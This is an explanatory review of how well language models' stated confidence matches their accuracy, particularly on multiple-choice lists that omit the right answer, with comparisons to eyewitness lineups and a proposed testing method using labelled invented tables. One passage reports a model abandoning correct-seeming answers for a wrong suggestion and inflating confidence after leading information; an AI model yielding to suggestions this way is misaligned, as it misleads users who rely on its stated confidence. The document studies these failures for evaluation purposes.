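A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can still make confident errors when no option on a list is right. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a calibration error of only 2.8 points for Jev's choices from lists. Jev was slightly overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets. The small open model Gemma-4-E4B was much more overconfident, averaging 93.6% confidence and 72.8% accuracy.

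Michael and colleagues asked 11 chat and reasoning models to state their confidence in their answers as a percentage. Average confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death and say how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years of the true age. For a margin of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34% when the true chance was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, it averaged 81% when the true chance was 92%.

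The five reasoning models adjusted their confidence much better on this task than the other six models. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and five models yes-or-no reasoning questions from the same set. People were right 66% of the time and estimated their accuracy at 70%. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

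The gap between people and models was much smaller among the most confident answers. People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, compared with 80% to 86% for the three best models. When stated confidence was ten points lower, accuracy was about five points lower for people and about 25 points lower for GPT-4o and o1. At 90% confidence, that implies about 76% accuracy for people and 55% to 61% for those two models.

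Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that models have little sense of the limits of their knowledge. But it also makes a small fall in a model's stated confidence highly informative. A tester could correct the scale by treating "90%" as about 58%, if the pattern held for new questions.

Average confidence can also be close to accuracy when confidence is almost useless for picking out right answers. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) compared people and chatbots on predictions about American football games. ChatGPT's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and people were slightly underconfident. But the rank correlations between confidence and correctness were only 0.05 to 0.24, with no clear difference between people and chatbots. The later paper added newer versions, and Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that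 the researchers found overconfidence in different models over two years.

### Stated confidence on bad lists

Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked five models 500 medical exam questions, first with the right answer listed and then with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. In the table, a pick is confident if the model stated a confidence above 80%.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-7B |
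|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answer listed | 83% | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| Average confidence, listed | 81% | 91% | 90% | 99% |
| Average confidence, removed | 69% | 86% | 87% | 100% |
| Confident wrong picks, listed | 3% | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| Confident wrong picks, removed | 19% | 43% | 42% | 76% |

The table leaves out LLaMA-3 because its published figures conflict, with more confident wrong picks than wrong picks in total.

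GPT-5 used the exit option on 19% of the altered questions, half as often as GPT-4o. But when it picked a wrong option, it was confident 23% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A user who discarded GPT-5's less confident picks would therefore remove most of the wrong ones, though probably many right ones too.

If half of a user's lists lacked the right answer, at most 56% of GPT-4o's confident picks would be right, and at most 79% of GPT-5's. For every 100 lists of each kind, GPT-4o would make at most 78 confident right picks and 61 confident wrong ones, 18 from lists with the answer and 43 from lists without it. The percentages are upper limits because the study doesn't report how many right picks were confident.

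The exit option may have made GPT-5 look worse than it is. A medical question contains the same information after an answer is removed from its list, so a model that knew the missing answer could reasonably regard "insufficient information" as false. The original lists also had no exit option, so we can't tell from them how it would have affected correct answers.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added notes to the original questions, warning that clinical details might be incomplete. Even the strongest note lowered GPT-4o's average confidence by only about one point and GPT-4o-mini's by four. They interpret these small drops as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the questions were complete and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model's confidence would not be expected to fall much.

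### Comparing models with witnesses

Confident answers are more often right than unsure ones for both witnesses and models, at least when the model's list contains the answer. The parallel is weaker when the list doesn't contain the answer, because a model's user can't rule out invalid picks the way police rule out picks of fillers.

Praise after a lineup makes mistaken witnesses remember having been more certain. An equivalent test would be to praise a model's invalid pick and then ask how sure it had been, but these studies didn't do that. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) provides the closest evidence. In that study, a model committed to an answer and then received a wrong suggestion. When it had limited means of checking, it adopted the suggestion in 64 of the 141 cases where its first answer was wrong, but in only two of the 68 where it was right. When it could check fully, it adopted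 the suggestion in three of 212 cases. A tester can undo the effect by starting a new conversation without the suggestion, which police can't do with a witness.

Leading information can also inflate a model's confidence before it answers. In the same study, showing the wrong suggestion first raised average confidence from 45.6 to 69.2 out of 100, while accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.0%. Garrioch and Brimacombe found a similar effect when lineup administrators expected witnesses to choose a particular person. The researchers treated the model result as exploratory, so it needs repeating, preferably on lists with no right answer.

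The evidence on harder distractors is mixed. Unfair lineups make confident witnesses less accurate. When Munot replaced random passages with related ones, d1's confidence in its wrong choices rose from 0.49 to 0.67, but Jev's barely changed and Luna's fell. To test whether related passages make confident models less accurate, a tester would also need lists that contain the right answer alongside each kind of distractor, and would compare the accuracy of confident picks between the two.

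The comparison fails if a tester treats repeated replies from one model as if they came from many witnesses. Each witness has her own memory, but a model's repeated replies come from the same training. When Sun and colleagues repeated their test five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time. If a tester asks n questions m times each, and r is the correlation between replies to the same question, the replies are worth about this many independent ones:

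nm ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

With 200 questions, five repeats of each and a correlation of 0.9 between replies to the same question, 1,000 replies give about as much information as 217 independent ones. Adding questions would therefore help far more than adding repeats. But if the questions are varied enough, a tester can learn how reliable a particular model's answers are when its stated confidence is 90%, which police can't learn about a witness from one lineup.

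Researchers have barely tested how confident models are when they reject every option. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts an abstention as zero confidence in one measure and leaves it out of another. Either treatment may suit "I don't know", but a model can be very sure that none of the options is right. Tahermazandarani and colleagues average picks and abstentions together. In college mathematics, GPT-4o-mini's token probability rose by 0.048 when it correctly chose "none of the above" and didn't change when it picked a wrong option. That is too little evidence to show whether models' confidence, like witnesses', is less informative for rejections than for picks.

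### The analysis to run

A tester should present each question with and without its right answer, keeping the same exit option both times. The model should then rate its confidence that the option it picked is right or, if it rejected them all, that every listed option is wrong.

The ratings need a clear meaning. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a prompt with three levels:

| Confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
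|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | above 80% |

The last column follows from the points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected scores at the three confidence levels are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6, and the best level to choose changes where the two highest scores are equal. The same points can apply to rejections. Models often ignore stated penalties, so the tester still has to check how accurate the responses at each level are.

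Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both versions, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Right picks | Wrong picks, answer listed | Invalid picks | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 6 | 24 | 80% |
| Medium | 30 | 8 | 20 | 52% |
| Low | 10 | 10 | 16 | 28% |

| Confidence | Rejections, answer listed | Rejections, answer removed | Share of rejections that are right |
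|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 60 | 94% |
| Medium | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| Low | 7 | 35 | 83% |

A tester who used only the lists that included the right answer would conclude that 95% of high-confidence picks were right. Adding the lists without it lowers that to 80%. If only a tenth of real lists lack the right answer, the figure is 93%, so the tester should weight the two versions to match the lists the model will receive.

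Every pick from the altered lists is wrong and every rejection is right, so accuracy on those lists alone cannot show whether confidence is informative. The tester can still compare how many responses at each confidence level came from each kind of list. High-confidence picks, right or wrong, came from lists with the answer 126 times and from lists without it 24 times, a ratio of 5.25. For low-confidence picks the ratio is 20 to 16, or 1.25. A high-confidence pick is therefore 4.2 times as strong a sign that the answer is present as a low-confidence pick. The same calculation for rejections gives a factor of three, so confidence is somewhat less informative for them in this example.

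The tester can build the same tables for token probability, agreement and P(True), using a new conversation for each true-or-false judgment. The area under an ROC curve then shows how well each measure separates right picks from all the wrong ones. A method from *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) is also worth trying. It asks for confidence first, then for the answer in a separate prompt, and it reduced overconfidence on ordinary questions.

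Calibration error alone isn't enough to choose between measures or models. In Cacioli's study, Llama 3 Instruct had a lower calibration error than Mistral (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's discriminability was 1.97 and Llama's was 1.39, though grouping the data another way lowered Mistral's figure to about 1.5.

To calculate margins of error, the tester should resample whole questions, keeping both versions and all repeats of each question together. As Kim and Jung did, the tester can also run a second analysis on only the questions that the model reliably solves when the answer is listed. This shows how confident the model is in its invalid picks when ignorance is a less likely cause.

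Before relying on a confidence cut-off, the tester should check it on new questions of the kind the model will face. *Jev-ToM* (2026) used several tests about what people know and believe, and kept only the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90. On two of those tests, about 47% of answers passed the cut-off, but 1.8% of the passing answers were wrong on one test and 34.9% on the other.
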